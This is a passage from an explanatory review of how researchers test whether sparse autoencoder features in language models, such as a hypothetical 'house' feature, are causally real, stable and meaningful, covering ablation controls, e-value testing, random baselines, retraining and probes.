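Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features tied to one word. Removing a feature for "house", for example, should lower the score of "house". They drew on 3.9 million features from six models and ran the test at 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. As controls, they removed features from the same SAE that were not tied to a single word and whose average strength was within a factor of two of the word feature's. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing the word features lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the controls did.

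Part of this result follows from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. Each feature's direction was close to a token's embedding, and Gemma 2 uses the same embeddings to score the next token, so subtracting the direction lowers that token's score almost automatically. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with controls that were equally close to an embedding. The difference was still significant in eight of the nine cases they checked.

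The effects were mostly small. For ordinary nouns, a group that would include "house", the average drop in the score was 0.063, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the score by more than 0.1. For number features, the average drop was 0.522. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the last quarter of the layers had 13 to 30 times the effect of those in the first quarter, so a control from a different layer wouldn't be a valid comparison. Each significant result applies to a group of features in one layer, and doesn't show that every feature in the group is necessary.

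### Effects on other concepts

An intervention on a house feature could outperform the control interventions and still affect many concepts besides houses. To look for such side effects, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, wrote a grammar that generated 382,884 sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science.

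Researchers trained several kinds of SAE on activation vectors from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The features looked well separated when judged by correlation, since most tracked at most one of the four concepts. However, each concept was spread over many features, and probes kept improving until they could use at least ten features.

The researchers then took the feature with the largest estimated effect on each value, such as "science", and turned it up to five times its maximum. Probes on the model's last layer measured what changed. The selectivity of a feature is

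$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the intended concept}|}{\text{sum of }|\text{changes in the other concepts}|}$$

Suppose turning up a house feature changes the log-odds that the text is about a dwelling by 3. If it also changes the log-odds of past tense by 1, positive sentiment by 2 and formal style by 1, its selectivity is 3 divided by the sum of those other changes, or 0.75. The score has no upper limit because that sum approaches zero as the side effects shrink.

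Ordinary ReLU SAEs had an average selectivity of 0.25 in Gemma 2 2B, so the unintended changes added up to about four times the intended one. The total is this large because it covers seven to nine values of the other concepts, each of which moved roughly half as much as the target. The best single features scored about 1. These side effects appeared even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the SAE's training text, so correlations such as positive sentences being mostly about science can't explain all of them.

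The effect of turning up two features together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features were not interfering with each other. Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint but not independent. If a house feature also makes text more cheerful, a researcher could predict the extra cheerfulness, but could not use the feature to make the model write about houses without also making the text more cheerful.

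The sentences came from templates, and five times the maximum is well outside a feature's normal range, so milder interventions on ordinary text might have fewer side effects. Still, the check is easy to add to a test of a house feature, because probes for tense and sentiment need only labelled sentences.

### Features built from known labels

Some side effects may be unavoidable because no intervention at that layer can change one concept alone. To judge what is possible, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) builds features from known labels and compares SAEs with them. The task, which GPT-2 small does well, is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

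Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. The feature for "the other name is Mary" is a difference in means, this time measured from the average for all the sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{other name is Mary}) - \text{mean}(h)$$

To change Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same token as it did with activation vectors from a sentence that contained Anna. For the SAEs, they removed one feature and added another.

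SAEs with the simple sparsity penalty did markedly worse than the labelled features. Top-k SAEs and another newer type were competitive with the labelled features, at least when trained on sentences from the task. An SAE did much worse when the researchers fixed its directions at their random starting values and trained only its other parameters, so the learned directions mattered.

Swapping one feature can also succeed when the dictionary has not isolated the concept. A dictionary could have a separate feature for every combination of names and order. Exchanging one of these for another would make the intended edit, but only by replacing nearly everything in the vector. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed feature accounted for. A feature for "a cottage for sale in the present tense" would have the same fault, because it combines the type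 of house with other information.

For houses, a researcher could derive the labelled feature from sentence pairs such as "The cottage was cold" and "The barn was cold". If replacing the cottage part of the activation with the barn part makes "bedroom" less likely, but the same edit with SAE features has no effect, the layer contains the information and the SAE features don't capture it. If neither edit has an effect, the researcher may be looking at the wrong layer.

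A feature can have the correct direction and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested this in small artificial networks whose true features were known. In a poor SAE, up to 77% of the features that matched a true one were causally inert, including some that matched almost perfectly, compared with 9% in an excellent SAE.

### Testing thousands of features at once

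A researcher who doesn't know which feature represents houses might test every feature in a dictionary. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 16,384 features gives about 819 false positives if none of them has a real effect. If 200 features have a real effect and the test finds them all, about 809 of the 1,009 features that pass are false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that interventions alone do not solve this problem.

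Researchers usually control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted features that are false. The standard method, Benjamini–Hochberg, uses p-values and relies on assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. Those assumptions are hard to check here because features in a dictionary overlap and researchers test them on the same text.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, found a way to control the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting that the effect exists. If there is no effect, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most one in 20, so a single feature needs an e-value of at least 20 to pass at the 5% level.

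In an invented example, a researcher compares the house feature with a matched control by placing a bet. On each house passage, the researcher removes the house feature, then separately removes the control, and compares the damage. The stake grows by half if removing the house feature does more damage and shrinks by half if removing the control does. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. If removing the house feature does more damage in 80% of passages, a starting stake of 1 typically reaches 20 after about 16 passages. The researcher can check the result after every passage and stop at any time, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value produces extra false positives.

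When there are $K$ features, the procedure (called e-BH) accepts the largest group of $S$ features whose e-values are all at least

$$\frac{K}{S\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will tolerate. The last column uses the invented bet with the 80% success rate.

| Features tested | Features accepted | e-value each one needs at 5% | Typical number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
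| 1 | 1 | 20 | 16 |
| 89 | 6 | 297 | 31 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 3,277 | 44 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 327,680 | 68 |

If $S$ features are accepted, each one that has no effect adds $1/S$ to the false share. Its e-value $E$ is at least $K/(S\alpha)$, so $1/S$ is at most $\alpha E/K$. A feature with no effect has an expected e-value of at most 1, and there are at most $K$ such features, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the e-values are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

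*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026) builds e-values from paired ablations. In GPT-2 small, on the names task that Makelov and colleagues used, the method accepted six of 89 candidates at the 5% level. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. A rival method, which compares real features with artificial ones that have similar correlations, accepted none. On an artificial task with known answers, Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

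Zero is well below the 5% allowed, which fits the observation in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) that the procedure tends to be overcautious, so it will miss some real effects. Shortlisting features before the test greatly lowers the e-value each one needs. If Khera had tested all 24,576 features of a typical GPT-2 dictionary, six accepted features would each have needed an e-value of 81,920 instead of 297. Researchers have to choose the shortlist using separate text, or the chance results that put a feature on it will count again as evidence for that feature.

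### Untested alternatives and backup features

Passing the test shows only that removing the house feature has a larger effect than the controls researchers tried. Removing a feature for buildings or barns might make "bedroom" less likely by just as much. Such features are more demanding controls than a past-tense feature, and if removing them has as large an effect, the label "houses" is probably too narrow.

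A feature that the model uses can also fail a test that removes it, because something else then does the same job. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) normally copy the right name in the task with Mary and John. Eight backup heads take over when researchers disable those three.

Cho and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy by removing a word's feature and reading the word's rank directly from the activation vector at the same layer. With the SAEs for two Llama-type models, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features, compared with 62% to 71% for the SAEs they tested on Gemma 2. They interpret the high figures as other features compensating. But the rank is measured before the change can affect any later layer, and it could also hold steady because the removed feature had contributed very little.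 The comparison between SAEs is also uncertain because the models differed.

Removing several features together is a better test for backups than removing them one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing either the house feature or the cottage feature raises the loss by 0.02, while removing both raises it by 0.40. Each feature can then substitute for the other, and testing them one at a time would have missed both. The control should also remove two features, because removing two does more general damage than removing one.

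In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared removing a feature for bright, clean signals with removing other features that were active about as often. Removing the bright-signal feature changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, and removing the others changed it by 0.024 degrees. Removing a group of 194 related features also had almost no effect in three of the four dictionaries they trained. In the fourth, it changed the output by about 10 degrees, but only because the group included a feature that the model depended on more generally.

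However, the researchers also trained a second output on the same activation vectors to predict how large the error would be, and that output did depend on the feature.

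## Could the feature come from the data or the method instead of the model?

Texts about houses share many words, so an SAE might find a "house" feature even in a network that has learned nothing. The feature could also depend on the SAE's random starting values or on how many features the researcher set it to learn.

To separate these possibilities, researchers change one part of the procedure and look for the feature again.

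| What the researcher changes | What it suggests if the house feature is still there |
|---|---|
| The language model's weights, replaced with random ones | Patterns in the text are enough to produce it |
| Part of the SAE, fixed at random values | The SAE didn't need to learn that part |
| The SAE's random starting values | It isn't an accident of one training run |
| The language model's random starting values | Other models trained on the same text have it too |
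| The number of features in the dictionary | It doesn't depend on one choice of size |

The feature is more likely to come from the model if it appears again after a change of starting values or size, and less likely if it also appears in a random network.

### Networks with random weights

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not interpret these features.

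An early informal experiment on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights, had a similar outcome. When every weight was random, the most interesting features were again for single tokens, and most of the others were active on more than a tenth of all tokens with no obvious pattern. When the experimenters kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, some features were for a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

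A random network could easily have a feature for the token "house". Each occurrence starts from the same embedding, and the random layers change it in much the same way, so the vectors stay close together. Tests with hard negatives and paraphrases would show that the feature responds to the token rather than the concept.

A label score might not show whether a feature comes from what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, a version with new random weights of the same average size and spread, and a version with random weights that kept its trained embeddings. As a control, they took the trained model and gave every token a new random embedding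 each time it occurred, so "house" had a different embedding each time. A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. So a good fuzzing score for a house feature in a large model is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about houses.

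These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random versions in their smaller models, and the earlier experiments used small models. The measurements differ too. Someone inspecting a feature for "nature" can see that it responds to just one word, but the feature still gets a high label score because the label "the word 'nature'" predicts its activity almost perfectly.

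To capture the difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity, across its top examples, that falls on token $t$. A feature active only on "house" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one whose activity is split equally between "house", "cottage", "flat" and "bungalow" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers. The control had high entropy throughout, even though its features made little sense, so a spread of tokens is a good sign only when a label also fits those tokens.

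Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random network for comparison, though they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. For a house feature, the comparison would mean also searching the dictionary of an SAE trained on the random network for its best "house" feature.

### Random directions in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, they fixed the encoder weights at random values, so the SAE could learn only its thresholds and its decoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

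The table gives results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing test measures how well a single feature can sort texts by properties such as topic or language, and guessing would score 0.50. The goal in the editing test is to change one fact about a city without changing others, as in the earlier example of Paris and Tokyo.

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
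|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but it would be fairer to say that the baselines come surprisingly close. The paper cites baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures use whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline kept up on all of them. The paper's significance tests favour the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

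The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a feature starts in a random direction $r$ and the direction for houses is $c$, at right angles to it. The SAE is allowed to learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the house direction, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of chance. Its encoder is completely free to learn. Label scores and probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder decides, so a strange decoder direction need not lower them. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7.

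In the editing test, researchers choose a whole set of features to change at once, and many random directions together can produce almost any edit. This may be why fixed random directions did much worse in the test with Mary and John, where the researchers swapped individual features. A claim about one house feature needs tests of that feature, because a large group of features could score well even if none of them represents houses.

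Still, the baselines show why the best match from a search can be misleading. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track any given concept by chance. Suppose the best house detector scored 0.95 in a trained SAE and 0.93 in a frozen one (both scores are invented). The 0.95 would then be poor evidence that training had found a direction for houses.

### Training the autoencoder again

Every SAE starts training from random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only those starting values. The features in an SAE have no natural order, so they matched features between SAEs with an algorithm that gives each feature exactly one partner and maximises the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They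 counted a feature as shared if both runs chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

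If every feature had an independent 42% chance of turning up in each of eight new SAEs, only about 1.3% would be missing from all of them. The features must therefore differ greatly, with some turning up nearly every time and others almost never. A researcher who finds a house feature in one SAE can't tell which kind it is without training another.

A feature with no match in a second SAE can still be meaningful. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often not in English. If a house feature does not appear in a second SAE, that SAE may not have learned it.

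The overlap also depends on how people train the SAE. It fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than Top-k SAEs did. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, found over 90% of features were shared.

The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on part of the usual data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It used the same standard for a shared feature. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

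| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a researcher who watched only the training loss might stop long before the features had settled. Partners that fell short of the standard could be quite different, such as a feature for medical words, including those about cancer, paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the starting values, so these figures don't include the effect that Paulo and Belrose measured.

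The published features for cabins and dwellings in Gemma 2 come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in that collection. Finding a dwelling feature in several of these SAEs is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in SAEs with independent starting values.

Researchers can train several SAEs and report how many contain the feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also combined the distinct features from different runs into new SAEs, which were more stable and explained as much of the variation as the originals. They found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare patterns in the surface form of the text.

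As a group, the unstable features tended to occupy the same regions of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. One SAE might divide text about dwellings into cottages, flats and mansions, while another divides it into property listings, novels and news. None of the features would match, but the two groups could cover roughly the same directions. In that case, the claim that this region is about dwellings would be better supported than any individual feature's label.

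### The same feature in another model

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model, starting from different random values, and trained a new SAE on it. To compare features across the two models, they ran both on about 41 million tokens and correlated the features' activity. One feature in the second model had a correlation of 0.91 with the original Arabic-script feature. The Hebrew and DNA features had counterparts with correlations of 0.92, and the feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, had one with a correlation of 0.85.

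The researchers had already picked out these features. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so typical features also replicated better than neurons.

The features' logit weights agreed much less. The two Arabic features both clearly raised Arabic tokens, but their weights had a correlation of only 0.23 because the many other tokens had small weights that looked like noise. In an extreme case, two features active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS One*, had an activity correlation of 0.98 but negatively correlated logit weights. The only token with a high weight in both models was the full stop that follows the abbreviation. Someone comparing house features in two models should therefore check the relevant tokens, such as "roof" and "door", rather than the whole vocabulary.

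If a feature also appears in a second model, it is unlikely to be an accident of training, but it could still come from the text both models learned from. Even two random networks could have matching features for the token "house". Comparing models is most informative for features that random networks lack, such as one that is active on descriptions of homes even when the descriptions have no particular word in common.

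### One house feature or twenty

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and that choice affects what the features are. For example, the San Francisco feature became two features and then eleven in larger dictionaries. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384.

The three base64 features reflected real differences. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit, and the digit feature gave digits much lower weights as the next token. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they noticed it was active on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. A house feature could likewise split into one for property listings and one for novels, because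 different words tend to follow "house" in each.

Splitting may never end. Paulo and Belrose cite *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025), which used a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to break an SAE's features into further features. By analogy, a cottage feature might split into "house", "small" and "rural". Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

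Peng and colleagues argue for a fixed set of underlying features. On their theory, a dictionary of any size finds the most common of these first, provided that it allows a suitable number of active features, and a larger one adds rarer ones. They tested two consequences in SAEs for models that turn whole texts into vectors:

- SAEs trained on different collections of text should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of features were shared across pairs of collections. With principal component analysis, an older method that does not look for sparse features, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%.
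- A broad feature that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary has room for it and its narrower relatives. The researchers looked at hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level, the most features turned up in dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000, and some broad features vanished at middle sizes and then came back.

If this holds for language models more generally, a house feature that is replaced by separate features for cottages, flats and mansions might reappear alongside them in a larger dictionary.

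The disagreement with Paulo and Belrose arises partly from counting different features. Their percentages cover every feature in a dictionary, including the many rare ones that a large dictionary adds. Peng and colleagues' best-known figure comes from tracking a small dictionary's features, which are mostly common, into larger dictionaries. A core of stable features and many unstable ones would fit both sets of results, but this would not show whether the unstable ones are failed attempts to find real features or whether the real features don't exist.

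Large dictionaries also leave out some concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. That dictionary had 34 million features, but about 65% were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million active. If a search for a houseboat feature finds nothing, the model may still represent houseboats.

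### Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and created vectors that each combined about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, settings that matched the data and were therefore very favourable to the SAEs.

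When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation. The Top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for slightly more than half of all the activity, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing nearly all the rare features.

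Concepts like houses are rare by this standard: GPT-2's house feature is active on about one token in 4,500. If the SAEs had recovered exactly the most frequent features, the cut-off would have been about one vector in 1,100 for Top-k and about one in 35 for the others. These cut-offs can't be applied directly to language models, because published dictionaries contain many features as rare as GPT-2's house feature. But the experiment is a reason to be more suspicious of a rare feature than a common one.

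When all 3,200 true features were equally common, the Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE recovered only three. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that the Top-k SAE's advantage carries over to language models, because on Gemma 2 its frozen versions performed nearly as well as the trained version, as they did for the other SAE types.

Less crowded tests give better results. In their own artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly if they had enough features and a suitable sparsity penalty. The small networks in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* stored 22 features in 8 dimensions, compared with 3,200 in 100. Here the outcome depended heavily on how many features a Top-k SAE could use at once:

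| Features allowed at once | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features, though its error was only about 1/34 of the highest. Each input contained fewer than two features on average, so an SAE that could use 13 had many more than it needed and could rebuild the vectors from the wrong ones.

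The same audit found that up to 77% of the matched features in a poor SAE (17 of 22 pairs) had no causal effect. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because only one of the 17 met the paper's standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90. When the author retrained the SAEs under stricter computing conditions, 18 pairs met the standard, and three of those had no causal effect.

The excellent SAE had two such failures with the same cause. The network had stored two features in opposite directions, like garden and tax law in the earlier three-number example, and the SAE had learned one feature for the whole axis. The matching procedure ignored the sign of the cosine, so a garden feature would also have counted as a nearly perfect match for tax law. ReLU keeps that feature at zero whenever the text is about tax law, so ablating it there does nothing. Holding it at a negative value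 would still push the network towards tax law. Comparing the signed cosines would have caught both cases.

### Does a linear probe find the same direction?

If a linear probe and an SAE yield the same house direction, that direction is less likely to be a by-product of either method. The comparison is useful only if the probe is sound.

Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, so a linear probe can correctly separate almost any 2,000 training texts, whatever their labels. Testing the probe on new texts reveals this kind of memorisation, but not whether the probe has merely memorised words such as "cottage", "flat" and "villa", because those words will appear in the new texts too.

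A control task measures how much the probe can achieve by memorising words. The researcher gives every word a random label, perhaps "yes" for "cottage" and "soup" and "no" for "villa" and "tax", and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. The same kind of probe then learns to predict these labels. They have no meaning, so it can succeed only by learning which word has which label. Suppose the house probe is right 95% of the time. If the control probe manages 60%, the gap is good evidence that the vectors contain something about houses in general. If the control probe manages 93%, the house probe may have learned little more than a list of words. (These figures are invented.)

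The researcher can keep some words, such as "bungalow", out of the probe's training texts and then test whether the probe recognises them. The researcher can also train a probe on a version of the model with random weights, which still gives "house" a consistent vector but contains no learned information about dwellings. The probe for the trained model should do clearly better, especially on descriptions that don't name the dwelling.

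Comparing the probe with the SAE feature takes some care because, as in the earlier case of cats and happiness, a good probe tilts away from overlapping concepts. Suppose the garden and house directions have a cosine of 0.6. A probe that detects gardens and ignores houses must be at right angles to the house direction, so the highest cosine it can have with the garden direction is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$$

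even if both methods have found gardens perfectly. It is therefore better to compare the probe's weights with the feature's encoder weights, which have the same job. The difference in means is a more natural partner for the decoder direction.

In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the probe. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore be far too high to be chance, but too low to call the two directions the same. The researcher could learn more by running the probe and the feature on the same new texts, including House speeches and passages about barns, and looking at where their results differ.

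Agreement between methods may be uncommon. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used prompts for 83 concepts to look for matching features in a published SAE for GPT-2 small, and found matches for only seven. One of those seven features was never active when its concept was present. A few features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so it is worth checking whether the feature closest to a house probe is also the closest to probes for other concepts, such as soup and tax law.

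## Does a feature that passes the tests represent a house?

A feature might pass every test so far even if the model does not use "house" as a unit in its computations. Such a feature is active on descriptions of dwellings in several languages, removing it makes "bedroom" less likely when removing a matched control does not, and it turns up again in other dictionaries. But some interpretability researchers have argued that a network may compute with a few general variables, and that an SAE may assign separate features to common combinations of them.

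### A house as low tree and high size

In this invented example, a layer has only two variables, one for how treelike the thing in the text is and one for how large it is. The texts are about only three things.

| Thing | Tree | Size | Penalty with features for tree and size | Penalty with a feature for each thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4λ | 10λ |
| Fir | 6 | 8 | 14λ | 10λ |
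| Bush | 4 | 3 | 7λ | 5λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, but the second has the lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours the second, which has separate features for houses, firs and bushes, although the layer has only the two variables. The house feature points along (0.28, 0.96). With encoder weights of about (−2.27, 1.70), its strength is 10 on a house and 0 on a fir or a bush.

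This feature would do very well in the earlier tests. It is active on every house and nothing else. Ablating it leaves (0, 0), so the model loses its predictions about houses. Clamping it on another text pushes the model towards writing about something large and not very treelike, which in these texts means a house. Yet the model has no variable for houses, and many of its vectors just happen to lie in the place that corresponds to "house".

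The difference matters for things the model has rarely read about. A bonsai would have a high value on the tree variable and a very low value on the size variable. A model that computes with these two variables could handle a bonsai sensibly, even though the dictionary has no bonsai feature. Someone reading the dictionary's list of features would have no reason to expect this.

### Why a language model might still have a house feature

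The two-variable layer does the same task on every text, whereas a language model does a huge number of unrelated tasks. With a separate variable for everything relevant to any of these tasks, the model could represent a 12-metre-high building, a Latin subjunctive and an unfinished line of code all at once. Such combinations almost never occur, so the model can store the variables in superposition. The variables for buildings would then be inactive on most text, and an SAE could find them even if several are active together whenever a building comes up.

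The size of the dictionary also affects what the SAE finds. Suppose there are 300 subjects, each with 50 variables that form 1,000 common combinations (these numbers are invented). A dictionary needs 15,000 features to cover the variables and 300,000 to cover the combinations. One with 16,384 features has room only for the variables, while one with a million also has room for the combinations. The penalty favours the combinations because it is usually lower for one active feature than for several. A house feature that appears only in a very large dictionary could therefore be a combination, or it could be a genuine feature too rare for a small dictionary to include.

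This reply shows that a language model can have sparse features, but not that "house" is one of them. The sparse feature might be "this text is about a building", with size, material and age as variables that matter only when that feature is active. A house would then still be represented by a combination of the building feature and those variables.

### Editing one attribute

An experiment can separate the two views by changing an attribute without changing the house feature's strength, and then the reverse. In the invented layer, the edits would look like this:

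| Edit | Tree and size | House feature | If later layers use the variables | If later layers use "house" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.8, 9.6) | 10 | | |
| Reduce size, keep the house feature fixed | (0.4, 6.4) | 10 | The model describes something smaller | The description hardly changes |
| Raise tree, keep size fixed | (7.2, 9.6) | 0 | The model describes something just as large but more treelike | The model loses its predictions about houses, including their size |

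The house feature's strength comes from the SAE, which later layers never see. The experiment tests whether they compute something similar for themselves.

In a real model, a researcher could estimate a direction for size from pairs such as "the huge dog" and "the tiny dog", and subtract it from the activation vector on "house". If the model then writes about a smaller house, it is using a size variable that houses share with dogs. To test whether it also uses a house feature, the researcher could remove that feature and add back its component along the size direction. If the model still answers correctly about size but no longer predicts "bedroom", it probably uses both the size variable and the house feature. The result may differ between layers, since an early layer could represent attributes that a later one combines into "house".

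### Some features or nearly all of them?

The attribute objection is most damaging to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a complete list of directions would describe everything the model represents. It is less damaging to a claim about one house feature, which needs only the weak form.

Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without looking at the rest of the model. This could be false even if the strong form is true. For example, a network might use one direction to count how many times it has repeated a step. People would be unlikely to work that out from the texts that activate the direction, because the count is not a property of the text.

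The choice between the strong and weak forms affects what researchers should conclude when they can't find a feature. In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah observed that an SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, though not all of them, but that Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so Olah estimated that at least 100 times as many features remain to be found. This estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each thing it knows about.

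A feature that passes the tests might not represent a house. A chess program can move its knights correctly even if the rule for moving them isn't written anywhere in the program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. A language model could likewise predict "roof", "rent" and "bedroom" correctly through many narrow mechanisms, without any single state that stands for a house. A search for a house feature would then fail, even though the model could write well about houses.

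### Concepts that need several dimensions

Other concepts may have a representation that needs more than one direction. It isn't enough for a concept to have several attributes, because each attribute could be a feature of its own. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define an irreducible feature as one that nobody can split into simpler parts by rotating and shifting the axes. It is reducible if its parts $a$ and $b$ are independent:

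$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

If the size and age of houses were unrelated in text, a two-dimensional feature for both would be reducible, because it would split into two independent features. A feature is also reducible if it is a mixture of separate groups, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. An example would be a feature for the type of house, with one direction each for cottages, flats and mansions and only one of them active at a time.

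A circle is neither. A point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two possibilities, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. Also, no straight line contains a large share of the points.

To look for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the shapes these vectors formed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score for irreducibility. An SAE feature for Tuesday would be only one part of the circle for the days of the week.

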